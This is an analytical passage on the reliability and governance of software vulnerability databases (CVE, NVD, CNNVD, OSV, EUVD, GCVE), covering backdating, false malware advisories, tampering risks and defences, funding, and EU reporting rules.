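The longest delay, 236 days, concerned software from Shanghai Adups Technology that came preinstalled on Android phones and sent their owners' text messages, contacts and call logs to a server in China. When CNNVD published a record, it disclosed only that a local attacker could read, write and delete files and gain extra privileges, not that the software was already sending out users' data.

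The study's statistics are less convincing. About 43% of the late entries were high-severity flaws, compared with a third of all flaws, and Recorded Future put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at 0.016%. But the NVD publishes severe flaws faster than others, so selecting flaws that it published within six days would produce a sample with a larger share of severe ones, even if CNNVD treated every flaw alike.

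Comparing flaws disclosed on the same day avoids some of this problem. Among the late entries from Microsoft's April release, CNNVD took 36 days to publish two low-severity flaws and 57 days to publish four that were more serious. For a set of Cisco flaws, it took 42 days for the low-severity ones and 148 for the rest. These differences suggest that CNNVD handled serious flaws separately, though they come from a few groups that the analysts selected.

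Recorded Future also examined 32 flaws used by malware linked to Chinese state hackers. CNNVD was first to publish 43% of flaws in general, so the analysts expected it to be first for about 13 of these, but it was first for only one. They concluded that the ministry had probably delayed the others while hackers were using them.

Two of the analysts' own figures weaken this conclusion. CNNVD published 30 of the 32 flaws within six days of disclosure, which would have given the hackers little extra time. The NVD also published 11 of the 13 Equation Group flaws they examined before CNNVD did, and that group is associated with America's National Security Agency. The NVD seems to publish flaws that matter to attackers quickly, whichever country the attackers work for.

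In February 2018 the analysts checked the late entries again. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that CNNVD had backdated the original publication dates of 267 of the 268 flaws by an average of 57 days, so that it appeared to have published them at about the same time as the NVD or earlier. The Office flaw's date, for example, had moved from 7 June to 13 April, and the company had screenshots of both versions. Recorded Future also identified 75 more late entries from the autumn of 2017, 72 of which CNNVD had backdated. The Register covered the findings that March in *China ALTERED its public vuln database to conceal spy agency tinkering* (2018).

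The changed dates are much harder to explain innocently than the delays. Recorded Future hadn't published its full list of late entries, so whoever changed the dates must have worked out which ones were late. The analysts found no changes among the ordinary records they checked, although they don't say how many they checked.

The evidence for the tampering is strong, but the ministry's use of particular flaws remains an inference. Recorded Future overstates the case when it calls the changes a tacit confirmation that the ministry was vetting flaws for its own use. Officials embarrassed by a report on their slowness would have had a reason to hide the delays, whatever the cause. *China’s national vulnerability database is merely a tool for its intelligence agencies* reports that CNNVD's officials didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

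During the delay, CNNVD's users could wrongly assume they were safe, and the backdating then made the record inaccurate. Suppose hackers had used the Office flaw on 15 May 2017 against a company that relied on CNNVD. The company would have had no warning, but an investigator who later read the altered record would conclude that it had ignored one for a month. In China, a company can be legally and financially responsible for a security failure. These flaws were public elsewhere, whereas under a 2021 rule product makers must also report new flaws to the Chinese state.

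### Malware on the NVD's web servers

On 8 March 2013, a firewall at NIST detected suspicious activity and blocked unusual traffic from leaving the network. Staff took the NVD offline, found malware on two web servers and traced it to a software vulnerability. Visitors saw only a message, which SecurityWeek reproduced, that the database had "experienced an issue with its Web Services".

The explanation came out the following Wednesday, in an email from NIST that the security researcher Kim Halavakoski had posted on the social network Google+. An anonymous tip led The Register to the post, which it reported in *US national vulnerability database hacked* (2013).

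Nextgov's *Hackers penetrate NIST software flaw database* (2013) quotes NIST as saying it had no evidence that the NVD or its other public pages "contained or were used to deliver malware to users". The statement doesn't cover whether the intruders had changed a severity score or a version number.

To find out whether an intruder had altered the NVD's records, NIST would have needed to know when the break-in began and compare the live data with a copy from before then. *US government vulnerability database compromised*, from iTnews, says the servers may have been infected for months. If so, recent backups could have contained any changes too. Malware on a web server doesn't prove that an intruder could edit the database behind it. There is no good reason to think that anyone altered the NVD's records in 2013, but the absence of malware on its pages doesn't rule it out.

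CRN's *National Vulnerability Database Recovers Following Website Hack* reported that the NVD came back on a Friday, at least a week after the shutdown, while staff were still restoring related sites. Companies could presumably keep using data they had already downloaded, but it would have lacked anything published since.

### How npm removed stylus

Web developers use stylus to write style sheets, which control how a web page looks. On 23 July 2025 npm, which GitHub owns, removed stylus. *When Vigilance Causes an Outage*, by the security company Checkmarx, explains that an account belonging to one of the package's maintainers had published a different, malicious package. The account was banned, and every package associated with it, including stylus, was labelled malicious. Checkmarx couldn't establish whether a person or a program had made that decision.

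GitHub published an advisory for malware in stylus, numbered GHSA-fh4q-jc76-r59p, and npm replaced the package with an empty placeholder. In *Stylus*, a forum discussion, a user of the business software framework Frappe quoted npm's notice: "This package contained malicious code and was removed from the registry". Checkmarx describes the removal as a response to the advisory, but according to timestamps that developers compared that day, the removal came 55 seconds earlier. Whichever came first, the two warnings were not independent, because the same company was responsible for both.

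GitHub published a malware advisory about another package, supabase, and later withdrew it as a false positive. In the original text, which OSV preserves in *Malicious code in supabase (npm)*, GitHub told readers to consider any computer with the package "fully compromised" and immediately replace every password and key stored on it, using a different computer. A company that followed such instructions because of a mistaken advisory about a widely used package could lose days of work.

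The immediate damage in the stylus case was failed builds. A build is the automated process that turns source code into a working program, and many projects download their packages from npm each time they run one. The Frappe user hadn't chosen stylus himself; it came with a plugin his software used.

The outage lasted about 12 hours. Stylus's maintainers drew attention to it on social media, then worked with GitHub and npm to verify that the package had never contained malicious code.

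There were good reasons to doubt the advisory from the start. It covered every version, and developers pointed out that malware would have had to go unnoticed since 2010. The latest release dated from the previous October. Checkmarx's own researchers soon found no evidence of malicious activity.

Companies that kept private copies of npm packages had a shorter outage or none, because they could examine stylus and decide for themselves. But such companies may also be slower than npm to block a package that really is malicious. Some other developers bypassed the removal by installing stylus directly from its source code on GitHub, which could have been dangerous if the warning had been true. Checkmarx worried that criminals might offer malicious workarounds, but it knew of no confirmed victims.

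npm had made a similar mistake in January 2018, before GitHub owned it. According to npm's *Incident report*, a spammer published a package with a description copied from a legitimate one by a developer called floatdrop. npm's spam filter connected the two accounts, and an employee deleted floatdrop's account and all 102 of his packages without looking any further.

Staff realised their mistake within a minute, but they took 41 minutes to restore the account and almost four hours to close the incident. Meanwhile, other users published new packages under 11 of the deleted names. Ten were exact copies of the originals and the other contained text from the Bible. If any had been malicious, projects that depended on the original name could have installed it automatically.

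npm responded with a 24-hour block on reusing deleted names and required a second reviewer for urgent removals outside working hours. It also concluded that its employee would have recognised a legitimate developer if the tool had displayed the age of his packages, the number of versions and how many other packages depended on them. The same information would have raised doubts about the stylus warning.

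### When machines share a mistaken warning

In the stylus case, a company issued a warning about packages on its own site, but other warnings pass through databases that several companies use. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) collects reports of malicious packages from many contributors, and OSV publishes them. One report in May 2026 concerned FastAPI, a popular Python framework for building web services.

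The report came from Amazon Inspector, an automated security service. OSV's *Malicious code in fastapi (PyPI)* (2026) records its reasoning. Version 0.136.3 had added an optional component called fastar, which the documentation didn't mention and whose name resembled FastAPI's. The report treated this as an attack "regardless of what 'fastar' currently contains", so it classified the release as containing malicious code without identifying any.

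OpenSSF's repository imported the report at 05:52 UTC on 26 May, and its withdrawal is dated 13:04, about seven hours later. According to Gooding's *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives*, it was one of 157 false reports withdrawn that day. Amazon Web Services says OpenSSF's maintainers rigorously review its contributions before accepting them. Any review of this report failed to stop it, even though its own text showed how little evidence there was.

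GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains how the company now imports OpenSSF's reports too. GitHub publishes the advisories without a human reading each one, and automatically alerts projects that have opted in. It argues that a malicious package can steal passwords immediately, so a review that takes days would help the attacker. It keeps human review for ordinary vulnerabilities, where working out the affected versions takes more care.

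GitHub also contributes its own npm advisories to OpenSSF. When GitHub tested the import, it found that more than half of the new npm reports each month had come from GitHub itself. The importer uses a field recording each report's origin to discard these. Without this filter, GitHub could receive one of its own mistakes back from OpenSSF and treat it as independent confirmation.

### Where an attacker could interfere

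An attacker could mislead a registry's users at several points between the arrival of a report and the deletion of a record. In the table, the times for intake, distribution and deletion come from real cases, and the other two are estimates.

| Point of control | False signal | Who would probably notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | False alarm | The software's maintainers or packagers | About a day for the first fabricated SQLite records |
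| A CNA's account | False alarm, distorted record or wrongful rejection | The CNA, the maker or the person who found the flaw | Perhaps hours for an alarming new record, months for a quiet rejection |
| Enrichment | Wrong severity, product or version range | The maker, or someone comparing sources | Perhaps days if the score is too high, much longer if it is too low |
| Distribution | Altered, outdated or missing record | Someone with an earlier or separate copy | Up to four months for CNNVD's dates |
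| Deletion | False alarm if a package disappears, false all-clear if a warning does | Developers whose builds fail, but possibly nobody if only a warning is gone | 22 minutes until the first user's report in npm's 2018 case |

False alarms are usually easier to discover than missing warnings because they create work for people, who then complain. When npm removed stylus, builds stopped across the world. If someone had instead deleted a true warning about stylus, every build would have kept working.

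An intruder could use a stolen CNA account just as quietly. For example, the intruder could log in as the CNA that published the Quillnet record and reject it as a duplicate. The rules require an explanation, but a plausible one takes only a sentence. The NVD could copy the false rejection within an hour, and scanners would then stop warning companies that still run version 2.3. The maintainer and the researcher know the flaw is real, but they have little reason to look at the record again once version 2.4.1 is out.

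The consequences of a break-in would depend on whose account it was. A small project's account covers a few products, while GitHub's covers flaws in many unrelated projects. Publishing hundreds of false records through GitHub's account would attract attention, so a few small changes to existing records would probably go unnoticed for longer.

Changes at the enrichment stage can be even smaller. If someone altered the NVD's data to list Quillnet's flaw as affecting versions only up to 2.2, scanners would miss it at companies running 2.3, even though the description remained correct. Lowering the severity score would leave the alert in place but could move it to the bottom of a company's list.

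An attacker can sometimes get a package removed without breaking into the registry. The 2018 spammer caused npm to delete 102 packages by copying one description, apparently without intending to. In the stylus case, one malicious upload from a maintainer's account made the package unavailable even though nobody had changed its code. Someone could do either deliberately to disable a package or discredit its developer.

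Where the false data enters also determines whether comparing copies will reveal it. If an intruder alters one company's copy of the CVE list, it will differ from the others, but a change to the original will soon spread to the copies.

### What the defences would catch

The CVE Program publishes its records in a public GitHub repository that keeps earlier versions, so anyone can see when a score rose, a version disappeared from a record or a record was rejected. If someone stole a CNA's account, the CNA could list every change made since the day of the theft and reverse the false ones, but only once somebody had noticed the theft. A maker would be much more likely to notice if a program emailed it whenever anyone changed a record about its products.

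A change history is less useful for detecting alterations made by the organisation that keeps it. If CNNVD had kept one, the officials who altered the dates might have altered the history too. Recorded Future detected the altered dates because it had its own screenshots and data.

An append-only log makes such rewriting detectable. It relies on a hash function, *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint and gives a completely different result if even one character changes. Each new entry *r*<sub>n</sub>, whether a record or a correction, gets a fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

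*h*<sub>n</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>n−1</sub>, *r*<sub>n</sub>)

Changing an old date therefore changes the fingerprint of that entry and every entry after it. A researcher who had saved only CNNVD's latest fingerprint in October 2017 could have shown in February that someone had rewritten earlier entries, but would have needed an old copy of the database to show which ones. The registry can still correct errors, but each correction appears as a new entry beside the old one.

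Web browsers already rely on similar logs to detect improperly issued website certificates. Their main weakness is that a dishonest operator can show different versions of the log to different readers, so independent observers have to compare the fingerprints they receive. A log also can't show how long an agency kept a report before entering it, and it would have preserved July's fabricated SQLite records like any others.

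A digital signature lets readers check that a record hasn't changed since the publisher signed it. The publisher calculates the signature from the record's text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If NIST signed NVD records with a key kept away from its web servers, an intruder on those servers could alter a severity score but couldn't produce a valid signature for the altered record. Users could then check the data themselves after a break-in like the one in 2013.

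A signature proves who published a record, provided nobody has stolen the key, but it doesn't prove that the record is true. MITRE published the fabricated SQLite records and GitHub published the stylus advisory, so their signatures on those records would have been valid.

CNNVD could have signed both the original dates and the false ones, but signatures would still have strengthened the case against it. Two validly signed versions of the same record with different "original" dates would be very hard to deny, whereas a screenshot can be dismissed as a forgery.

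Users also can't tell from signatures on individual records whether any records are missing. An intruder could give them last month's data, correctly signed but without the newest vulnerabilities. The publisher can prevent this by signing the whole collection with an expiry date, so that users' software rejects expired copies.

Requiring a second person to approve a change would stop an intruder who has only one employee's password, and it might have stopped the employee who deleted floatdrop's packages. It works best when the second person looks at different evidence, because two people who had read only a fabricated SQLite advisory could easily have agreed to publish it. A second approver would not have prevented CNNVD's changes if the people in charge wanted them.

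Requiring a second approval to withdraw a published CVE record would make the most damaging use of a stolen CNA account harder. It would add little time or expense, because CNAs withdraw only about two published records a week across the whole programme, judging by those with 2025 numbers. Requiring two approvals for every new record would be slow and expensive.

GitHub protects its imports in three ways. If a run would create more advisories than a set limit, the importer publishes none of them and alerts staff. Each advisory is traceable to the change in OpenSSF's repository that introduced it, and staff can withdraw a whole batch at once. The limit should catch a flood of false reports, but a single false report about a package as popular as FastAPI could get through. When triggered, the limit would also hold back any genuine warnings in the same run. Withdrawing a batch corrects GitHub's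 database but doesn't undo what people have already done in response to an alert.

Delaying a machine's response to a warning gives people time to object, but the delay can do serious harm when the warning is true. In an attack on LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models, the malicious code was available for 2 hours and 32 minutes (PyPI, 2026). The first report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the package.

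LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, and 40–50% of those installations fetched the latest version automatically. That implies roughly 100,000 to 130,000 installations of the malicious code. If PyPI had been required to wait 12 hours after the first report before acting, as long as the stylus outage lasted, there could have been about half a million more.

The wait would also help only if someone told the maintainers about the warning. Stylus's maintainers needed publicity to get the mistake corrected, so waiting without telling them would only have postponed the outage.

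After a later attack on the telnyx library, PyPI quarantined the package automatically because people on its list of trusted reporters had flagged it. Automatic quarantine removes most of the delay after a report, but someone who stole a trusted reporter's account might be able to use it to quarantine a harmless package.

Users can instead adopt what PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, which makes their software ignore new releases until a set time has passed. A one-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM code, which PyPI quarantined well within a day of its release. It would also delay urgent fixes such as Quillnet 2.4.1, so users need a way to make exceptions.

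Registries could make a similar distinction between new and old releases. Quarantining an hour-old release inconveniences few people if the warning is wrong, and the registry can easily reverse it. Removing every version of a package that developers have used for 15 years is much more disruptive and much less likely to be urgent, so npm could reasonably have asked a second person to look at the code first.

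## The CVE funding scare of April 2025 and the search for alternatives

A registry can also fail because its operator's contract runs out. On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a vice president at MITRE, warned the CVE Board in a letter that MITRE's US government contract to run the CVE Program would expire the next day. He wrote that a break in service would weaken national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure.

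MITRE said that without a contract it would add no new CVE records and that the programme's website would eventually go offline. The existing records would have stayed on GitHub, so scanners could have kept recognising old flaws. Quillnet's maintainer could still have released version 2.4.1 with an advisory, but scanners that rely on CVE would have had no record of the new flaw to match. The hundreds of other CNAs couldn't have carried on as before, because they reserve numbers and publish records through systems that MITRE runs. The security company VulnCheck reserved 1,000 CVE numbers as a precaution, just over a week's supply for the whole programme at 2025's rate.

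The government extended the contract just in time by using an "option period" worth 11 months of support, according to Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding*. CISA later said that the problem was contract administration, not funding, although many people had blamed the Trump administration's budget cuts. DiMolfetta (2026) also calls the episode a "contracting fiasco" in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*. If CISA is right, a bigger budget wouldn't have prevented the scare. A second organisation able to run the systems would have made it much less serious.

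### Who pays now

The extension lasted until March 2026. CISA official Chris Butera had promised in August 2025 that the agency would "continue to fund" the programme, according to The Record (2025). CISA then signed a new contract with MITRE, but ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reported that even the CVE Board couldn't see its terms.

CISA still funds the CVE programme and MITRE still runs it. In August 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability response branch, said CVE was on sound financial footing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that neither the programme's annual budget nor the status of its intellectual property is public. Anyone hoping to take over CVE would need to know what it costs and whether they could legally use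 its name and data.

CISA also funds only part of the work. More than 530 CNAs now assign CVE numbers, mostly with their own staff and at their own expense.

### Four alternatives

The day after MITRE's letter, several long-serving CVE Board members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit they hoped would eventually run the programme. They wanted to make CVE more international and less dependent on one government, and had no plans for a rival database.

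The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a successor to CVE called the Global Vulnerability Catalog. The catalog would assign identifiers and maintain the basic records. Countries or regions would run separate services for other work, such as helping their own companies decide what to fix first. The catalog would keep all existing CVE numbers, and non-American governments would have a formal role in running it.

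The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD) in May 2025. It gives records EUVD numbers but builds on CVE identifiers. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, ENISA's top vulnerability management official, told a conference in August 2026 that he didn't see the database as "a duplication of effort whatsoever", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

GCVE differs most from the CVE model. CIRCL runs it from Luxembourg as a decentralised system in which each participating organisation assigns identifiers under its own rules. Each GCVE identifier includes the number of the organisation that issued it. The CVE Program is number 0, so CVE-2025-7709 becomes GCVE-0-2025-7709.

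| Alternative | Who assigns identifiers | Who validates a flaw | Who pays | Dependence on CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Foundation | Nobody yet; it would keep the CNAs | CNAs, as now | A mix of funders, if it took over | Complete, since it wants to run CVE |
| Global Vulnerability Catalog | A new international body, building on CVE's contributors | Mainly the contributors; software would reject badly formatted records | Governments, philanthropies and industry | Would inherit CVE's records and numbers |
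| EUVD | ENISA adds its own number | Usually the CNA behind the CVE record | The EU | High |
| GCVE | Each participating organisation | The issuing organisation, by its own rules | CIRCL with EU support; participants cover their own work | High for imported records, low for participants' own |

If CVE had stopped in April 2025, the databases that copy it would have kept their old records but lost their main supply of new ones. GCVE participants could have continued issuing numbers, but scanner makers would have had to start accepting them and matching each one to products. The CVE Foundation would have needed access to MITRE's systems or time to build its own.

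The catalog's format checks might have caught some of July's fabricated SQLite records, because MITRE had entered "n/a" as the vendor, product and version in at least one of them. But a forger could easily pass those checks by entering "SQLite" and "3.41.0".

### One record, copied three times

GCVE's *CVE-2025-7709* (2025) shows how much these databases share. The record describes a memory error in FTS5, SQLite's text-search extension. Google, the CNA, published it on 8 September 2025 with a severity score of 6.9. The GCVE page contains the original CVE record, the NVD's version and a copy from CISA, all with Google's description and score.

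Eighteen minutes after Google published the record, CISA added that a proof of concept existed, that an attacker couldn't automate the attack, and that the technical impact was partial. That was enough time to read Google's advisory but probably not to reproduce a memory error. The NVD had marked the record "Deferred" and added no score of its own.

Google's record and the NVD's and CISA's copies also share what looks like a formatting mistake, so comparing them would show no discrepancy. Google entered the affected versions as a single text string, `3.49.1 < 3.50`, although the CVE format has separate fields for the start and end of a range. The record lists every other version as "unaffected" by default. A person can guess what Google meant, but a scanner that read the string as the name of one release would find no match and treat every version of SQLite as safe.

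GCVE adds useful information from other sources. The page includes Red Hat's statement that one of its products is unaffected and an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) that there is a 0.3% chance of attackers using the flaw. It also links to a French government advisory about VMware products. The shared CVE number makes this information easy to combine, but none of it is a second test of SQLite.

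### CISA's case for control

In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, argues that CVE should stay under government leadership. He warns that private organisations would face conflicts of interest and might put "shareholder value over national security". He also argues that CISA is accountable to the American public, and that splitting up the programme would leave defenders without a common list.

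The point about shareholders would be a good reason not to hand CVE to a software company, but it is less persuasive against the CVE Foundation or the proposed catalog, which would have no shareholders. A non-profit could still hesitate to publish embarrassing records about its donors, so it would need rules to protect its staff from donors. But software makers already have considerable influence over CVE. Tod Beardsley, a Board member who used to work at CISA, wrote for runZero (2026) that the current Board was "pretty heavy with U.S.-based software vendors" and had no members from foreign governments.

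Government control can also create conflicts of interest, as the altered dates in China's CNNVD suggest. There is no comparable evidence against CISA, which isn't an intelligence agency. But CISA promises "conflict-free and vendor-neutral stewardship", and an agency that can lose its budget or receive political instructions doesn't automatically meet that standard.

In IT Pro's *The CVE system isn’t working*, Joe Brinkley of the security company Cobalt calls the CVE programme a "single point of failure", and João Oliveira of Checkmarx criticises its reliance on US government money.

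With more funders, the programme could continue if one government withdrew. However, the funders would take longer to agree on a budget, and each might want a say in the rules. A backup operator with working copies of MITRE's systems could keep publishing records if a contract lapsed. Neither change would make the records more accurate, since the same CNAs would still decide which flaws are real.

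Neither one would reduce the number of reports, either. Katie Noble, a CVE Board member who leads product incident response at Intel, said at DEF CON in August 2026 that she didn't think CVE could keep up with the influx. Lisa Olson of Microsoft, another speaker, said most regulators still wanted CVE to be the standard, but that the programme had to "rise to the moment" to avoid losing its place to a competitor.

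### A proposal to put CVE into law

In the summer of 2026, Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides proposed Amendment 812 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence policy bill. As Beardsley reads it, the amendment would place both the CVE programme and its Board explicitly under CISA. CISA currently sponsors the programme, and the Board governs itself.

The Board now has 21 full members and three liaisons. CISA holds three of those 24 seats and can't fill the others. The new Board would have at most 15 members. Up to seven permanent seats would go to the heads of CISA and NIST, or their delegates, and to designated Top-Level Roots. CISA's director would appoint the rest, who could include foreign officials, academics, researchers and open-source developers. On a full Board, the director would therefore hold or fill at least nine of the 15 seats, a majority.

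The amendment has some safeguards against political interference. The director would have to consider recommendations from Congress, industry, universities and others. At least five of the first appointees would have to come from the existing Board. They would serve for three or five years, and the director could remove members only for causes such as neglect of duty.

Any money Congress provided for CVE would remain available until spent, rather than expiring at the end of a financial year. CISA could also accept voluntary contributions from abroad. These provisions would make the programme's finances more stable, but Congress would still have to provide the money and CISA would still have to renew any contract with an outside operator on time.

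Beardsley sees advantages in a Board that could order the operator to update its website and demand better data. But he fears that formal US control would encourage other countries to set up their own numbering systems, though he notes that they work happily with NASA. He acknowledges that he could lose his Board seat under the amendment. CISA officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

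The House did not vote on the amendment that summer, and accounts differ on why. According to runZero, the Rules Committee on 29 June included it in the terms for debating the bill, and the House rejected those terms the next day. DiMolfetta reported in August that the committee hadn't selected the amendment. Both accounts could be right if the committee left it out of a later set of terms.

The Senate's draft didn't mention CVE when Beardsley wrote, and Senate Democrats blocked consideration of the bill in a dispute over Iran, The Record reported. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said the final version was still being negotiated. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Negotiators could still add the CVE provisions, but they would have little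 time before the new Congress begins.

### Do several databases catch more fakes?

Shane Fry of RunSafe Security told IT Pro that organisations get more reliable information from diverse sources. Whether that protects them from false records depends on how the sources check their data.

Suppose each of three databases wrongly accepts 5% of fabricated flaws. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three accept the same fake is:

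0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

If three databases each accept 5% of fake reports and check them independently, all three will accept the same fake one time in 8,000. If the second and third copy the first, all three accept one fake in 20, which is 400 times as many. Even a little copying removes most of the protection. If the second and third copied the first for only one report in ten and checked the rest independently, all three would accept about 0.51% of fakes, roughly 41 times the independent rate.

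Independent databases also help only if someone compares them. Suppose each one lists 90% of real flaws, and a company has to decide how many databases must contain a record before it acts:

| The company acts when | Fakes accepted, independent databases | Real flaws missed, independent databases | Fakes accepted, copies | Real flaws missed, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one lists the flaw | 14.3% | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
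| At least two list it | 0.7% | 2.8% | 5% | 10% |
| All three list it | 0.0125% | 27.1% | 5% | 10% |

The first row describes a feed that merges several databases and passes on every record. If the databases were independent, this feed would miss almost no real flaws but accept nearly three times as many fakes as a single database. Requiring all three databases to agree would remove nearly all the fakes but hide more than a quarter of the real flaws. Requiring two of the three to agree is a reasonable compromise in this example, but it has no benefit when the databases are copies of one another.

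The NVD, Red Hat and OSV mostly copied the fabricated SQLite records from MITRE. Petr Khartskhaev checked them independently for Fedora by reading the source code.

Even a fix from the software's maker may be weaker confirmation of a flaw than it seems. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said at DEF CON that AI-written reports can take so long to disprove that a maintainer may decide one "looks valid enough" and fix the reported flaw. Other databases could then cite the fix as evidence of a flaw that nobody had confirmed.

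Extra databases are more useful when information is missing. The software company Sonatype examined 1,552 open-source vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 and found that 64% had no severity score from the NVD. The NVD took more than six weeks on average to score the rest. Sonatype sells vulnerability data, so it benefits from showing gaps in free data, but NIST's decision to score fewer records is consistent with its finding. A company that also checks GitHub or a vendor's own advisories may get a score much sooner.

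### More than one name for the same flaw

Separate numbering systems can make it harder to tell whether two warnings concern the same flaw. Butera gave the example of attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, which involved four CVE numbers. Responders needed those numbers to be sure they were discussing the same flaws. If two registries had numbered the four flaws separately, responders would have had eight identifiers to match up.

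Databases can avoid this by listing each other's numbers, as EUVD and GCVE do for CVE records. The risk is greater when two organisations receive reports of the same flaw and neither knows about the other's report. If Quillnet's overflow had one number from GitHub and another from a GCVE participant, a company might install version 2.4.1, close the first alert and leave the second open. An engineer would then have to work out that there was nothing left to fix. Wrongly merging two similar flaws is worse, because someone might assume that one update had fixed both.

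Databases can disagree about a vulnerability even when they use the same CVE number. In *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports* (2019), Dong, Guo and colleagues used language-processing software to extract product names and versions from CVE descriptions and about 70,000 vulnerability reports, then compared them with the NVD. Only about 60% matched the NVD's entries exactly, and the disagreement grew over time. A mismatch doesn't show which source is wrong, and some differences may be harmless. But a scanner needs the exact version range, so a small difference can produce a false alarm or a missed flaw.

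These differences also affect the tools companies use. Imtiaz, Thorn and Williams (2021), in *A Comparative Study of Vulnerability Reporting by Software Composition Analysis Tools*, ran nine scanners on OpenMRS, a medical records system. For its Java components, the scanners reported between 36 and 313 different known vulnerabilities. Part of that gap comes from how each scanner identifies a program's components, but the researchers concluded that the accuracy of a scanner's database was also an important reason.

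Severity scores vary between public lists too. The Lunary flaw that exposed members' details is scored 6.5 in one and 4.3 in another. Seeing both scores is useful to an analyst with time to compare the reasoning, but a company that automatically fixes everything above 6 would fix this flaw only if it used the list with the higher score.

Microsoft's Elizabeth Eigner said at DEF CON that she saw no present risk of two separate systems emerging. Her view is plausible as long as EUVD and GCVE keep linking their records to CVE.

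### What a separate AI database would need

A new AI database should use existing CVE numbers for ordinary bugs in AI software. A second number, like the ones AVID gives the CVE records it imports, adds work for people matching records and doesn't provide a second check.

A separate database has a stronger case for assigning its own numbers to jailbreaks and other failures that CVE leaves out. But several such databases could easily give the same jailbreak many different numbers, because two prompts may exploit the same weakness in completely different words. To prevent this, their operators would have to agree on when two prompts count as one flaw and record each other's numbers when they find a match.

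Independent testing should be possible for many of these failures, because two organisations can send the same prompt to the same version of a model and count the dangerous answers separately. But if both use the same automated judge to identify those answers, they will share its mistakes. At least one should have people check a sample of the answers, and the record should state who ran each test and how.

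An AI database would also need a plan to keep running if it lost its operator. AVID depends on volunteers, and its jailbreak records usually have no CVE record as a backup. Other organisations could keep complete copies of the public records, as GitHub does for CVE. Funding from several sources would make a closure less likely, but if most of it came from AI companies, the people running the database would have an incentive to treat those companies' models leniently.

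Prompts that are too dangerous to publish are harder to back up. If only the database's operator has them, closing the database could destroy the evidence behind its records. A copy at a second organisation would guard against this, but it would also give attackers another place to steal the prompts from.

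## The EU's single reporting platform: a central store of unpatched flaws

Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to tell the authorities when attackers are using a flaw in one of their products, even if no fix exists yet. They file these reports on the Single Reporting Platform, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, built and runs. Unlike CVE or ENISA's public database, the EUVD, the platform holds confidential reports, so the main danger is that someone steals or misuses true reports rather than that users act on false ones.

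### When a company must report

The reporting duty comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) and applies to an "actively exploited vulnerability". ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) uses the Act's definition, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. ENISA's factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the flaw as "currently exploited", which is narrower because the Act also counts attacks that have already ended.

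Companies must also report severe incidents, for example when an attacker gets malicious code into the channel a maker uses to send out updates. The deadlines are:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
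| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month of the notification |

The 72-hour notification describes the product and the general nature of the flaw and the attack. The final report adds the severity, details of the fix and anything the company knows about the attackers. Article 14 sets these deadlines but none for the fix itself, so an unpatched flaw could stay on the platform for months. The company must also inform affected users, but according to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the European Commission thinks the company can leave out technical details that would help other attackers.

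The reporting period starts when a first assessment makes the company sufficiently certain that someone is exploiting its product, even if the company doesn't yet know the cause or the extent of the damage. If a customer reports an attack on Friday afternoon and staff don't read the ticket until Monday, the early warning may already be late. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue. The duty also covers products that a company no longer supports, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains.

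### Who sees the report

A company files its report with the national incident response team, or CSIRT, of the country where it mainly makes its security decisions. ENISA normally gets the report at the same time. The national team must then pass it without delay to its counterparts in the countries where the product is available. A report on a product sold throughout the EU therefore reaches 27 national teams and ENISA. The teams also give the necessary information to market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act.

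A national team may delay passing a report on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lists the permitted reasons:

| Reason for the delay | When the delay ends |
|---|---|
| The maker expects to have a fix or user guidance within 72 hours | After 72 hours, if neither has appeared |
| The report contains enough information to build an attack | When a fix or user guidance is available |
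| Other teams can protect people with only part of the report | When a fix or user guidance is available |
| The team is acting as intermediary in a coordinated disclosure | When delay is no longer strictly necessary and the parties consent |
| Another team has been breached or can't keep the report secret | When that team has dealt with the problem |
| The platform has been breached | When ENISA confirms that it is secure again |

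The first four reasons apply only if the risks of sharing the report outweigh the benefits, and if limits on how recipients handle it are not enough to control those risks.

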